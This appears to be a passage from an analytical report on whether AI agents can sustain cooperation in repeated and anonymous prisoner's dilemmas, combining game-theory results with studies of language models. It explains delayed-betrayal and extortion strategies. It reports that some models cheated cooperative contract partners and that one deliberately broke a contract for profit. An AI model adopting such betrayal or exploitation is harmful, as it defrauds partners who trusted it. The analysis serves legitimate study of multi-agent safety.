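A malicious partner exploits an unconditional cooperator in every round and a conditional cooperator only in the first. An agent that always defects can't be exploited, but it gets only 14 points with a partner that plays grim trigger or tit-for-tat, instead of the 30 it would get by cooperating.

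Unconditional cooperators are also at risk from agents that aren't malicious. A selfish agent might defect once to see what happens, and keep defecting if its partner doesn't retaliate. With an unconditional cooperator, it would earn 50 and its partner would earn nothing.

A benign agent that gives its partner's payoff equal weight should not exploit a cooperator, because doing so lowers the total. An agent that puts its own client first may well be tempted, as in Parfit's case of the two lawyers. A message would teach a naive agent's owner as much as exploitation would, and the owner could still fix the problem before a malicious agent finds it. Even testing for the weakness does damage if the partner plays grim trigger, because a single defection permanently ends its cooperation.

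This is not a reason for benign agents to be unconditional cooperators themselves. A malicious agent that gets 50 from a partner instead of 14 has more to use against everyone else. (Some programs that read a partner's code before they act do exploit unconditional cooperators, which raises the same question again.)

### Betrayal when the stakes are high

A cleverer malicious agent than the one described so far would cooperate until its partner trusted it with something valuable, and then defect.

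*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who jointly decide how much is at stake while neither knows whether the other will betray it. In one equilibrium, they start with small stakes. In *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), one party sets a stake between 0 and 1 in each round. The other either cooperates or betrays the first, and betrayal ends the relationship.

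Suppose that at the full stake, cooperation gives each party 1 per round and betrayal gives the traitor 20 once. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, cooperating forever is worth only 10, so an agent with these payoffs will eventually betray its partner. If the stake is now a tenth of its full size and will be full in the next round, betraying now is worth 2, while cooperating now and betraying in the next round is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1. The traitor therefore cooperates while the stake is small, and its partner learns nothing from this good behaviour.

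The stake has to rise slowly to make the traitor reveal itself early. Betraying at stake s yields 20s, while waiting one round to betray yields s plus 18 times the next stake. The traitor therefore gains nothing by waiting if the next stake is at most 19/18 of the current one, a rise of about 5.6 per cent. At that rate, it takes 43 rounds to get from a tenth of the full stake to the full stake. Two honest agents that build up the stake this way each earn a discounted total of about 1.9, compared with 10 if they had trusted each other from the start.

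Cooperation can survive delayed betrayal, but it may be slow to build. Hua and Watson prove that an equilibrium with some trust exists whatever the proportion of traitors, as long as some agents are honest. *Starting Small and Commitment* similarly finds that when both sides are uncertain about each other, honest partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

People seem to find a reasonable way to divide the stakes between earlier and later rounds by themselves. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had students play pairs of prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed total at stake across the two rounds. An earlier experiment with randomly set stakes had found that joint earnings were highest when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. Students who could propose the split moved towards that one, and earned more from it than students who had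 it imposed on them. If the first round is worth too little, cooperating in it reveals almost nothing about a player because it costs them almost no money.

Starting with small stakes and raising them slowly works because the traitor is impatient. A saboteur that cares only about the damage it does, and doesn't mind waiting, gains by waiting for the highest stakes, however they are scheduled to rise, so a slow schedule delays the harm without reducing it. The only protection against such an agent is a permanent limit on what it can damage, however good its record.

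### Extortion

A cleverer exploiter might also never betray its partner outright. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can force an unequal division on its partner while leaving the partner better off cooperating. This extortioner bases its choice only on the previous round, cooperating with a fixed probability after each of the four possible outcomes. The second column gives the probabilities from one of Press and Dyson's examples.

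| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Change from its last action, times 26 | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player's surplus is its payoff minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so going from certain cooperation to an 11/13 chance is a change of −2/13. In a long game the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so these changes average zero. The last two columns are identical, so the last one also averages zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

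The partner can still choose how large both surpluses are. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 a round and the extortioner averages 3.73. If it always defects, both get 1. A selfish agent that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff will therefore probably end up always cooperating, as it did in all of Press and Dyson's simulations. Remembering more past rounds doesn't help the partner. The extortioner can't demand everything, though, because as its share grows, the partner's payoff from cooperating falls towards the 1 it gets by defecting, and its reason to cooperate disappears.

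Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, but it forces the two averages to be equal. If one player forces equality and the other forces its own surplus to be three times its opponent's, both surpluses must be zero. A tit-for-tat agent that meets an extortioner therefore ends up in mutual defection. It avoids exploitation but averages 1, when it could have averaged 1.91 by giving in. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner notices and lowers its demand, which Press and Dyson point out won't happen if it has "gone to lunch".

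Extortion also fails between extortioners, because each demands three times the other's surplus, so neither gets more than the 1 point. This helps explain the finding in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that extortion doesn't last when successful strategies spread, unless extortioners can recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) concludes that generous strategies do better than extortionate ones in evolving populations. The evidence from people is mixed. One laboratory experiment appeared to refute Press and Dyson's prediction, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) argues the opposite. Even if extortion dies out in a population, an attacker with a single long-term victim might still profit from it.

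### Mistakes that look like malice

Agents also defect by accident. For example, a search may time out, causing an agent that meant to send good results to send junk. If each action goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, two grim-trigger agents have about an even chance of getting through 34 rounds without a mistake, and the first mistake ends their cooperation for good.

Tit-for-tat recovers no better by itself. If one agent defects by mistake, its partner retaliates in the next round, the first agent retaliates for that, and they alternate defections until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half taking turns exploiting each other, and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent averages about 2.25 a round instead of 3, even if mistakes are very rare.

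An agent should interpret a defection differently depending on when it happens. If a tenth of partners always defect and the rest defect by mistake 1 per cent of the time, a partner that defects in the first round is malicious with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. A partner that has already cooperated twenty times isn't one that always defects, so its defection is either a mistake or a delayed betrayal. The amount at stake is then better evidence of which it is than the partner's record.

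The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. An agent could play tit-for-tat but cooperate a quarter of the time after its partner defects. Two such agents take about four rounds, on average, to return to cooperation after a mistake. But when δ is 0.9, a selfish partner gains by defecting occasionally if the agent forgives more than about 26 per cent of defections.

Forgiveness also removes the limit on what the agent can lose to a malicious partner. An agent that forgives a quarter of defections loses an average of another quarter of a point in every round after the first. Its total falls from 9 to 6.75, and the malicious partner's rises from 14 to 23. An agent could restore the limit by forgiving only a fixed number of times.

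It would be better to forgive only honest mistakes, and messages may help with this. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gave language-model agents different personas and compared games with and without messages. Agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. Agents with another persona nearly always defected, with or without messages. An exploiter can also apologise, so an apology is useful only if the partner's next few actions match it.

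### When a few reciprocators are enough

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows which round will be the last. If two selfish agents know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, both will defect in the hundredth, because no later round remains in which either could be punished for it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both defect from the start.

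A little doubt about the partner can reverse this conclusion. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models two selfish players, where the column player thinks there is a small probability q that the row player is committed to tit-for-tat. If the row player ever defects after its partner has cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish, and both defect from then on. The row player therefore has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. The column player, seeing only cooperation, has good reason to cooperate too.

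Kreps and colleagues calculate how long this lasts. With the standard payoffs, the selfish row player imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if q is 10 per cent and 602 if it is 1 per cent, however long the game is. If q is 10 per cent and the game lasts 1,000 rounds, nobody defects in the first 937 rounds, provided the players avoid equilibria that both could improve on. The true number of cooperative rounds may be higher, since these limits are deliberately rough.

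Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can last even if both players know that the row player is selfish rather than committed, as long as the row player isn't sure that the column player knows. The column player then pretends to be fooled, because both players benefit. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict their behaviour well.

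A small share of committed reciprocators can do more good than a small share of malicious agents does harm, at least in long games. A partner that always defects reveals itself in the first round, and its victim loses one point, whereas selfish agents can keep cooperating for hundreds of rounds because their partner might be a reciprocator. But this effect depends on what the players are unsure about. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then one possible equilibrium, but there is also one without it.

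Selfish agents that imitate reciprocators still defect near the end, and in a related model they may behave badly even before then, despite the value of a good reputation. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) studies a patient player that meets a new partner every round, where each partner can see the player's whole record. For example, a firm might earn 2 from a customer who pays a high price for good work, 3 if that customer gets poor work, and 1 from poor work at a low price. Customers pay the high price if they think good work is at least as likely as poor work. Li and Pei's theorem implies that in some equilibria a very patient firm does good work only about a third of the time, even though it could earn nearly 2 a round by always doing good work.

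### Language models in repeated dilemmas

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including the standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most games lasted ten rounds, which the prompt specified. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models played against 13 fixed strategies, including always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other.

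The table shows how often four of the models cooperated across the ten games.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 9 | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 2.8% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The first three models are conditional cooperators, and a malicious partner would get little from them after the first round. Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round. If it then cooperated 4.5 per cent of the time against a partner that always defects, it would lose about 1.4 points over ten rounds of the standard game, compared with 1 for grim trigger. The frontier Claude models also cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated, although they could have exploited it without retaliation. One older model, Llama 3.3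 70B, cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14 per cent), so a partner could gain by defecting.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games until the last round, when it never cooperated, much as Kreps and colleagues would predict for a selfish player. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have applied the backward reasoning.

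The models rarely forgive defections, which protects them from defectors but could reduce cooperation when they play each other. If two agents followed Opus 4.6's averages in a long game, each would cooperate only about 38 per cent of the time, because they would stop cooperating more easily than they would start again. Forgiving a quarter of defections would raise this to about 78 per cent. These figures are rough, because the averages combine different games, and Affonso ran each frontier model only once against each strategy in each game.

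Results for newer models are less reassuring about exploitation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents as customers and suppliers under written contracts. When the other party broke the contract immediately, the agents responded in kind in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games, though some were slow. Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 points of utility as a supplier before it stopped dealing with a defector. But the agents also often cheated partners that cooperated. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a cooperative baseline agent by defecting in up to 42 per cent of games. In one small-scale case of delayed betrayal, an Opus 5 supplier deliberately broke its contract once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

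A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 per cent of defections by customers as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of those by suppliers. A partner that treated every broken contract as malicious would therefore often be wrong about suppliers.

The two studies used different tasks and different models, so they don't show that Claude models have become less cooperative. But Affonso found large changes between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. An agent that has learned over many rounds that its partner reciprocates may have to relearn how its partner behaves when the partner's operator installs a new model.

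## Large populations in which agents are anonymous

On a large open platform, an agent often can't recognise a partner it has met before. Suppose 100 agents swap search results, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the platform pairs them at random each round. No agent learns who its partner is or how that partner has treated others. Grim trigger no longer works against an individual, because a victim can't single out the agent that cheated it.

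### Punishing everyone

Selfish agents can still cooperate in such a population, as Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* and Ellison (1994) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*. Under what economists call a *contagion* strategy, each agent cooperates until it sees a defection, then defects against everyone it meets. The number of defecting agents roughly doubles each round at first, so a single defection spreads to almost everyone in about nine rounds in a population of 100, and in about 24 rounds in a population of a million.

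A selfish agent that starts the contagion earns 5 a round while it still meets cooperators, but it soon earns 1 a round instead of 3. In the population of 100, the prospect of this loss deters it if the discount factor δ is above about 0.89, compared with 0.5 when two agents can recognise each other. In larger populations, δ needs to be only slightly higher, because doubling the population delays the collapse of cooperation by about one round.

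The threat works only if agents would carry it out. An agent that sees a defection in the first round knows that hardly anyone else has seen one. If it is patient, it may prefer to keep cooperating because this slows the contagion and protects its future earnings. Pei (2023, *Lecture 16*) explains that Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming a heavy loss for anyone who cooperates with a defector, and that this loss must be implausibly heavy in large populations.

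Ellison made the punishment milder instead. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. Ellison sets the chance of this amnesty so that the punishment only just deters the first defection. An agent that has already seen a defection then prefers to defect, because the contagion has already started and one more defector adds less to it than the first did. Very patient agents don't need the shared random number. They treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and keep any contagion within its own game. If δ is 0.99, agents give the next round of the same game a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so they act as if they were less patient.

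Contagion depends on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, punishing immediately benefits the punisher. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) considers buyers who choose between an expensive and a cheap product, and sellers who choose how much effort to make. A buyer who has met one lazy seller expects the next to be honest, so a buyer who switches to the cheap product loses money now and spreads distrust that affects later trades. The paper's solution is an opening phase in which buyers don't punish. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) goes further and proves a folk theorem for nearly all games of this kind, without any records or communication. But all these results assume that every player is rational.

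### One permanent defector

If one of the 100 agents always defects, the first agent it meets starts defecting in the second round, defection spreads, and cooperation is over by about the tenth. Ellison recognised that with one such player, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation" (quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, 2020). If each agent is malicious with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that a population of N contains no malicious agents is (1 − m)ᴺ. When m is 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent for 100 agents and 0.7 per cent for 500.

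Amnesties can restore cooperation after accidental defections, but not when some agents always defect. Ellison proved that cooperation survives if every agent occasionally defects by mistake, provided that mistakes are rare, because after an amnesty everyone can expect nearly everyone else to cooperate. A permanent defector restarts the contagion in the next round. Pei adds that agents learn from experience, so one that has met many defections may conclude that many agents are permanent defectors and ignore the next amnesty.

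Contagion is also a poor strategy for benign agents, because it requires them to defect against partners that have done nothing wrong. This lowers the pair's combined payoff and turns the partner into another defector. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, cite experiments in which subjects' behaviour didn't match contagion, and suggest this is because a few committed players are enough to break it.

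### Why no other strategy does better

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that even strategies more sophisticated than contagion cannot sustain cooperation when a few agents always defect, if the population is large, the agents are anonymous and the number of malicious agents is unpredictable. They call the result an *anti-folk theorem*.

In their model, N agents play the same game repeatedly. Each is either selfish, which they call rational, or malicious, which they call bad. A malicious agent always takes one particular action, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. Anonymity means that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. The agents may even see a perfect record of what everyone did, but it doesn't help them because they can't match it to their next partner.

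The proof starts by supposing that one selfish agent copies the malicious ones. If n agents are malicious, the population then behaves exactly as it would if n + 1 were malicious and nobody had deviated. The others can punish the copier only by treating its behavior as evidence of an extra malicious agent, which punishes everyone.

The quality of that evidence depends on how predictable the number of malicious agents is. Sugaya and Wolitzky's measure Δ compares the probability distribution of the number of malicious agents among the others with the same distribution shifted up by one to allow for the copier. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If agents turn malicious independently, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of malicious agents. For example, if a large population contains one malicious agent on average,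 the chance of there being none is about 37 per cent in the original distribution and zero in the shifted one. No other event has a larger difference, so Δ is about 0.37. When the average number n̄ is large but still a small part of the population, Δ is about 1/√(2πn̄).

Next, they compare the average payoffs of selfish and malicious agents. In equilibrium, a selfish agent must do at least as well by following its own strategy as by copying a malicious agent. If it copies one, it gets what a malicious agent gets when there is one more of them. That extra agent changes the probabilities by at most Δ, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so

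selfish agents' average payoff ≥ malicious agents' average payoff − Δ.

This result, Lemma 1, holds in any anonymous game and means that malicious agents can't do much better than selfish ones when Δ is small.

But malicious agents *do* earn more whenever selfish agents cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky call an action *pairwise dominant* if an agent that takes it always earns more, by at least some fixed amount c, than an agent in the same population that takes any other action. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, since a defector and a cooperator face the same mixture of partners and the defector does better against each kind. If selfish agents cooperate in a fraction γ of rounds, malicious agents therefore earn at least γc more. By Lemma 1 this advantage is at most Δ, so γ can be at most about Δ/c. The comparison needs at least one malicious agent, and allowing for the possibility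 that there are none adds at most another Δ:

γ ≤ Δ + Δ/c = ((1 + c)/c) Δ.

Finally, let b be the most that one agent can change everyone's combined payoff by switching to or from defection. Let U be the average payoff in the population and U* the payoff if everybody defects. Only a share 1 − m of agents are selfish, so

|U − U*| ≤ (1 − m) · b · ((1 + c)/c) · Δ.

(Sugaya and Wolitzky write z instead of m.) As the population grows and Δ falls towards zero, average welfare in every equilibrium approaches its level under universal defection.

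This bound does not depend on the discount factor, δ, because patience makes the future matter more but can't make an individual easier to detect or punish. With a recognisable partner and a δ of 0.9, selfish agents could cooperate even if 94 per cent of partners were malicious, but in a large anonymous population, a malicious share far below 1 per cent can be enough to prevent cooperation at any δ.

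### How many malicious agents it takes

A simple version of the prisoner's dilemma gives an agent 3 for exploiting its partner, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Dividing by 3 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1, so that mutual cooperation pays 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3. (In Sugaya and Wolitzky's notation this is G = L = 1, where G is the gain from exploiting a cooperator and L the loss from being exploited, each relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation.)

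A defector earns 1/3 more than a cooperator against any partner, so c is 1/3 in a large population. An agent that switches to cooperation loses 1/3 and gives its partner 2/3, so b is also 1/3. If m is small, the bound is (1/3) × 4 × Δ, or (4/3)Δ. Full cooperation would raise welfare by 1/3, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 1/4.

The table's third column gives the largest part of that gain the bound allows. The last column uses a tighter bound from an earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), which covers only the prisoner's dilemma and averages over the selfish agents alone.

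| Average number of malicious agents | Δ | Largest share of the gain from cooperation | Same, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | No limit | 74% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 16% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 5% | 2.5% |

With one malicious agent on average, the published bound doesn't rule out any level of average welfare. It starts to rule some out at about three. With 100, average welfare must be within about 0.05 of the 1/3 that mutual defection gives. This holds even in a population of 100,000, where an agent would meet a malicious one only once in a thousand rounds. The limits are looser for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but with 100 malicious agents on average, the tighter bound still allows only 16 per cent of the gain from cooperation.

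Malicious agents stop the others from cooperating even though the others hardly ever meet one and their direct losses are negligible. Cooperation fails because each agent can defect without anyone being able to tell. In a population of a million with an m of 1 per cent, the share of malicious agents is almost certain to be very close to 1 per cent, but their number typically varies by about 100 either way, so one more defector can't be detected.

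In the earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky stress the importance of uncertainty about the number of malicious agents. If everyone knew that exactly 100 of 1,000 agents were malicious, a 101st defector would eventually show up in the totals, and the population could threaten to stop cooperating if one did. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient selfish agents could then get about 80 per cent of the gain from cooperation, though they don't prove it. However, it is hard to imagine anyone knowing the exact number on an open platform.

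### Noise and impatience

The economists Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) found other reasons why cooperation might fail in large groups, by studying players who see only a noisy summary of what the group did. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) generalises these results using *differential privacy*, a standard from computer science that limits how much one person's data can affect the probability of any published result. If the signals players see meet this standard closely enough, one player's action barely affects how others behave later, so players must act in each round almost as if it were the only one.

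More patience can overcome this problem. Suppose that a defection changes the probability of any signal by at most 1 percentage point, and that defecting gains an agent 1/3 on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. When the discount factor δ is 0.9, all future rounds together have 9 times the weight of the present one. A defector therefore risks losing at most about 0.09, which is too little to outweigh its gain of 1/3. When δ is 0.99, it could risk losing up to 0.99, which could be enough to deter it. For this reason, Pai and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed discount factor. The theorem holds even without malicious agents.

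The anti-folk theorem of Sugaya and Wolitzky holds even with perfect logs and any degree of patience. A platform therefore could not avoid its result by keeping better logs or making relationships last longer, as it might do in response to noise.

### Smaller groups

Dividing the population into smaller groups helps because a small group may contain no malicious agents, but it also leaves each agent with fewer trading partners. In their earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the amount of trade is proportional to group size, N, and that patient agents use contagion strategies. The average payoff is then proportional to N(1 − m)ᴺ, which is highest when N is about 1/m.

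If m is 1 per cent, the best size is therefore about 100. Even then, only 37 per cent of groups are free of malicious agents, and cooperation collapses in the rest. About 82 per cent of groups of 20 would be free of them, but these smaller groups would have only a fifth of the trade and so do less than half as well overall. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that better strategies would raise the best size to about 2/m in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

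These calculations assume that malicious agents are scattered at random. An attacker who can choose which groups its agents join could ruin a thousand groups of 100 with only a thousand agents, one in each. Small groups therefore protect their members only if somebody controls who joins.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI agents

AI agents on an open platform can be close to anonymous if new accounts are easy to create and no memory carries over between sessions. Agents that can talk before they act can still identify themselves, because, as Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, two players can agree on a password when they first meet and use it later. Honest agents can then recognise each other, but a defector can drop its password and pose as a newcomer. How much identification helps therefore depends on how agents treat newcomers and how often the same two agents meet.

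Uncertainty about the number of malicious agents is smooth (Δ is small) if many agents turn malicious independently. It isn't smooth if the agents are all copies of one model that an attacker can take over only as a whole. An agent that hasn't been taken over then knows that no other has been, so Δ is 1 and the theorem sets no limit. Selfish copies could cooperate by threatening contagion, because nobody would mistake a lone defector for part of a background of malicious agents. Failures that coincide therefore help cooperation here, although they are a weakness when a group has to outvote its saboteurs.

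Such an advantage is easily lost. Suppose an attacker adds between 0 and 99 malicious agents to a population of 100,000, with each number equally likely. Then Δ is about 0.01, as low as it would be with an average of about 1,600 independent malicious agents. The attacker needs only about 50 agents on average because uncertainty about their number, rather than the number itself, undermines cooperation. The agents do not have to be sure of m, since uncertainty about m usually makes the number of malicious agents even harder to predict.

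The theorem requires nearly uniform matching. Let R be the chance that the most likely pair of agents meets, divided by the chance for the least likely pair. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma if R² is less than 1 + G. With the payoffs used here, G is 1, so the most likely pair can meet at most about 41 per cent more often than the least likely. A one-off marketplace or a forum that shows posts at random might come close to uniform matching, but two companies' agents that handle the same invoices every week don't. When matching is very uneven, a cooperator that mostly meets other cooperators can earn more than a defector elsewhere, and the proof fails. Selfish agents might still fail to cooperate, but for other reasons.

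The bound on γ also requires defection to be pairwise dominant. A stag hunt between random pairs doesn't meet this condition, because a stag hunter earns more than a hare hunter when most others hunt stag. Defection is pairwise dominant in the bargaining game, because once anyone has left, the leaver has 1 and those who stayed have 0. The bound therefore applies to the bargaining game, and selfish agents rarely stay if Δ is small.

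### Agents that value everyone's payoff

Suppose all the non-malicious agents want to maximise total welfare. They then have the same utility in any situation, because they all value the same total. No action can give one of them more utility than another, so c is 0 and the theorem does not limit their cooperation.

Benign agents don't need to punish anybody to cooperate, and the limits on m from the one-off meeting between strangers still apply. Those limits depend on the share of malicious agents, not on how predictable their number is. One hundred malicious agents among 100,000 can nearly end cooperation between selfish agents, but benign agents still cooperate because the risk of meeting a malicious agent is one in a thousand.

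Anonymity still hurts benign agents, because they can't stop a malicious agent from exploiting them repeatedly. With a δ of 0.9, a malicious agent that meets a new cooperator every round gets a total of nearly 50, compared with the 14 it would get from one conditional cooperator. If its gains harm others, benign agents can therefore tolerate only the small share of malicious agents that they could tolerate in a one-off meeting, however often they trade.

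Most AI agents put their own users first, at least to some extent. Suppose that every non-malicious agent again gives its partner's payoff a weight of w, whoever the partner is. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator yields 3 and cooperating with one yields 2 + 2w. Defecting against a defector yields 1 + w and cooperating with one yields 3w. Defection is better by 1 − 2w in both cases. After rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, c is (1 − 2w)/(3 − 3w), which gives these limits on how often the agents can cooperate:

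| Weight on the partner's payoff (w) | 100 malicious agents on average | 10,000 malicious agents on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 4% |
| Above 0.5 | No limit | No limit |

An agent with a w of 0.4 cares a good deal about its partner, but in a large enough population it ends up defecting almost as often as a selfish agent. Once w is just above 0.5, cooperation is worthwhile for its own sake, so a small difference in training could decide whether a large anonymous population cooperates at all. An agent that disregards malicious partners' gains needs a slightly higher w to make up for the risk of being exploited. With a w of 0.75, it cooperates only if m is at most a third.

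The change is less abrupt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The theorem applies only if w is below a quarter, while an agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator only if w is above two-thirds. Between these values, agents cooperate some of the time without any threat of punishment. When w is one-half, for example, they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting if two-thirds of their possible partners cooperate.

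Real populations will probably contain benign, selfish and malicious agents together. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend their theorem to populations in which some agents follow any other fixed strategy, such as benign agents that always cooperate. The selfish agents still almost always defect, no matter what the benign ones do. Suppose that 70,000 agents are benign, 29,900 are selfish and 100 are malicious. The malicious agents do little direct damage, but their presence lets selfish agents pass for malicious ones when they defect, and the benign agents then meet a defector in at least a quarter of rounds. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defecting agent's user gets 1 point more in every round than a benign agent's user.

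In a long two-player game, a small chance that the other player is a committed reciprocator could keep selfish agents cooperating for hundreds of rounds. A few committed reciprocators can't have that effect in a large anonymous population with an unpredictable number of malicious agents, because they can't direct rewards or punishments at the agents that earned them.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

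People cooperate much less when they can't expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. Most of the language models did not show a similar drop. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma went from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

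We can't tell from the rates alone whether these models care about their partners or ignored the difference between the two conditions. Either way, a population of such models could keep cooperating where the theorem predicts that selfish agents would stop, and a malicious agent could exploit them indefinitely.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put persistent defectors (five by default) into a population of 104 language-model agents. The agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the defectors present, overall cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent when they ran on GLM-4.7.

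The five defectors' own moves account for part of each drop. Assuming they defected every time, the other 99 agents cooperated about 87 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5 and 69 per cent on GLM-4.7, down about 8 and 9 percentage points. This is a moderate effect from a 5 per cent malicious share. However, it is weak evidence about anonymous populations, because the agents played repeated games in pairs and could respond to a particular partner's defection. Five rounds are also too few to show a slow collapse.

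Small groups can get a reluctant member to cooperate even without knowing who it is. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents that saw only anonymous labels decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. A Qwen agent defected completely when grouped with other Qwen agents, but in a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, cooperation stayed at 99.5 per cent for all 20 rounds. Cooperation failed when there were two defectors and no agent enforced contributions. The Qwen agent adapted to the others, so it was closer to a selfish agent than to a malicious one, which would have kept defecting in a group of any size.

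## Identity, reputation and reports about others

Suppose the platform now shows every agent its partner's name. Each of the 100 agents that swap search results can then play grim trigger separately with each partner. A malicious agent loses its victims' cooperation, and it no longer ends cooperation among the others. But in a population of N, an agent meets a given partner only once in N − 1 rounds on average, so many rounds may pass before a victim can punish the agent that cheated it.

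With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cheating a partner gains 2 points now and loses 2 points at every later meeting with that partner. The discounted number of later meetings is δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) on average. A selfish agent cooperates only if this is at least 1, which simplifies to

(1 − δ)N ≤ 1.

For cooperation to hold, each agent must expect to play at least as many rounds as there are agents. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round, so δ must be at least 0.99 for 100 agents, compared with 0.5 for a single pair. When δ is well above this minimum, malicious agents have little effect on cooperation. At 0.999, selfish agents would still cooperate with strangers even if 95 per cent of those strangers were malicious. In a population of a million, though, an agent would have to expect at least a million rounds.

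Contagion, where agents who encounter defection start defecting themselves, can sustain cooperation in large populations, but one permanent defector destroys that cooperation. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study populations where agents recognise each other but seldom meet the same partner twice, and where each agent has a small, independent chance of being malicious. They prove that if agents can't talk, cooperation disappears as (1 − δ)N grows, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of agents.

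Third parties therefore have to identify and punish the particular agent that cheated. If agents can't talk to each other, third parties can identify a cheater only from how other agents act, and an agent that either cooperates or defects conveys at most one bit of information per round. A record of which of N agents have cheated takes about N bits, so passing it on takes about N rounds, which delays punishment too long to deter anyone.

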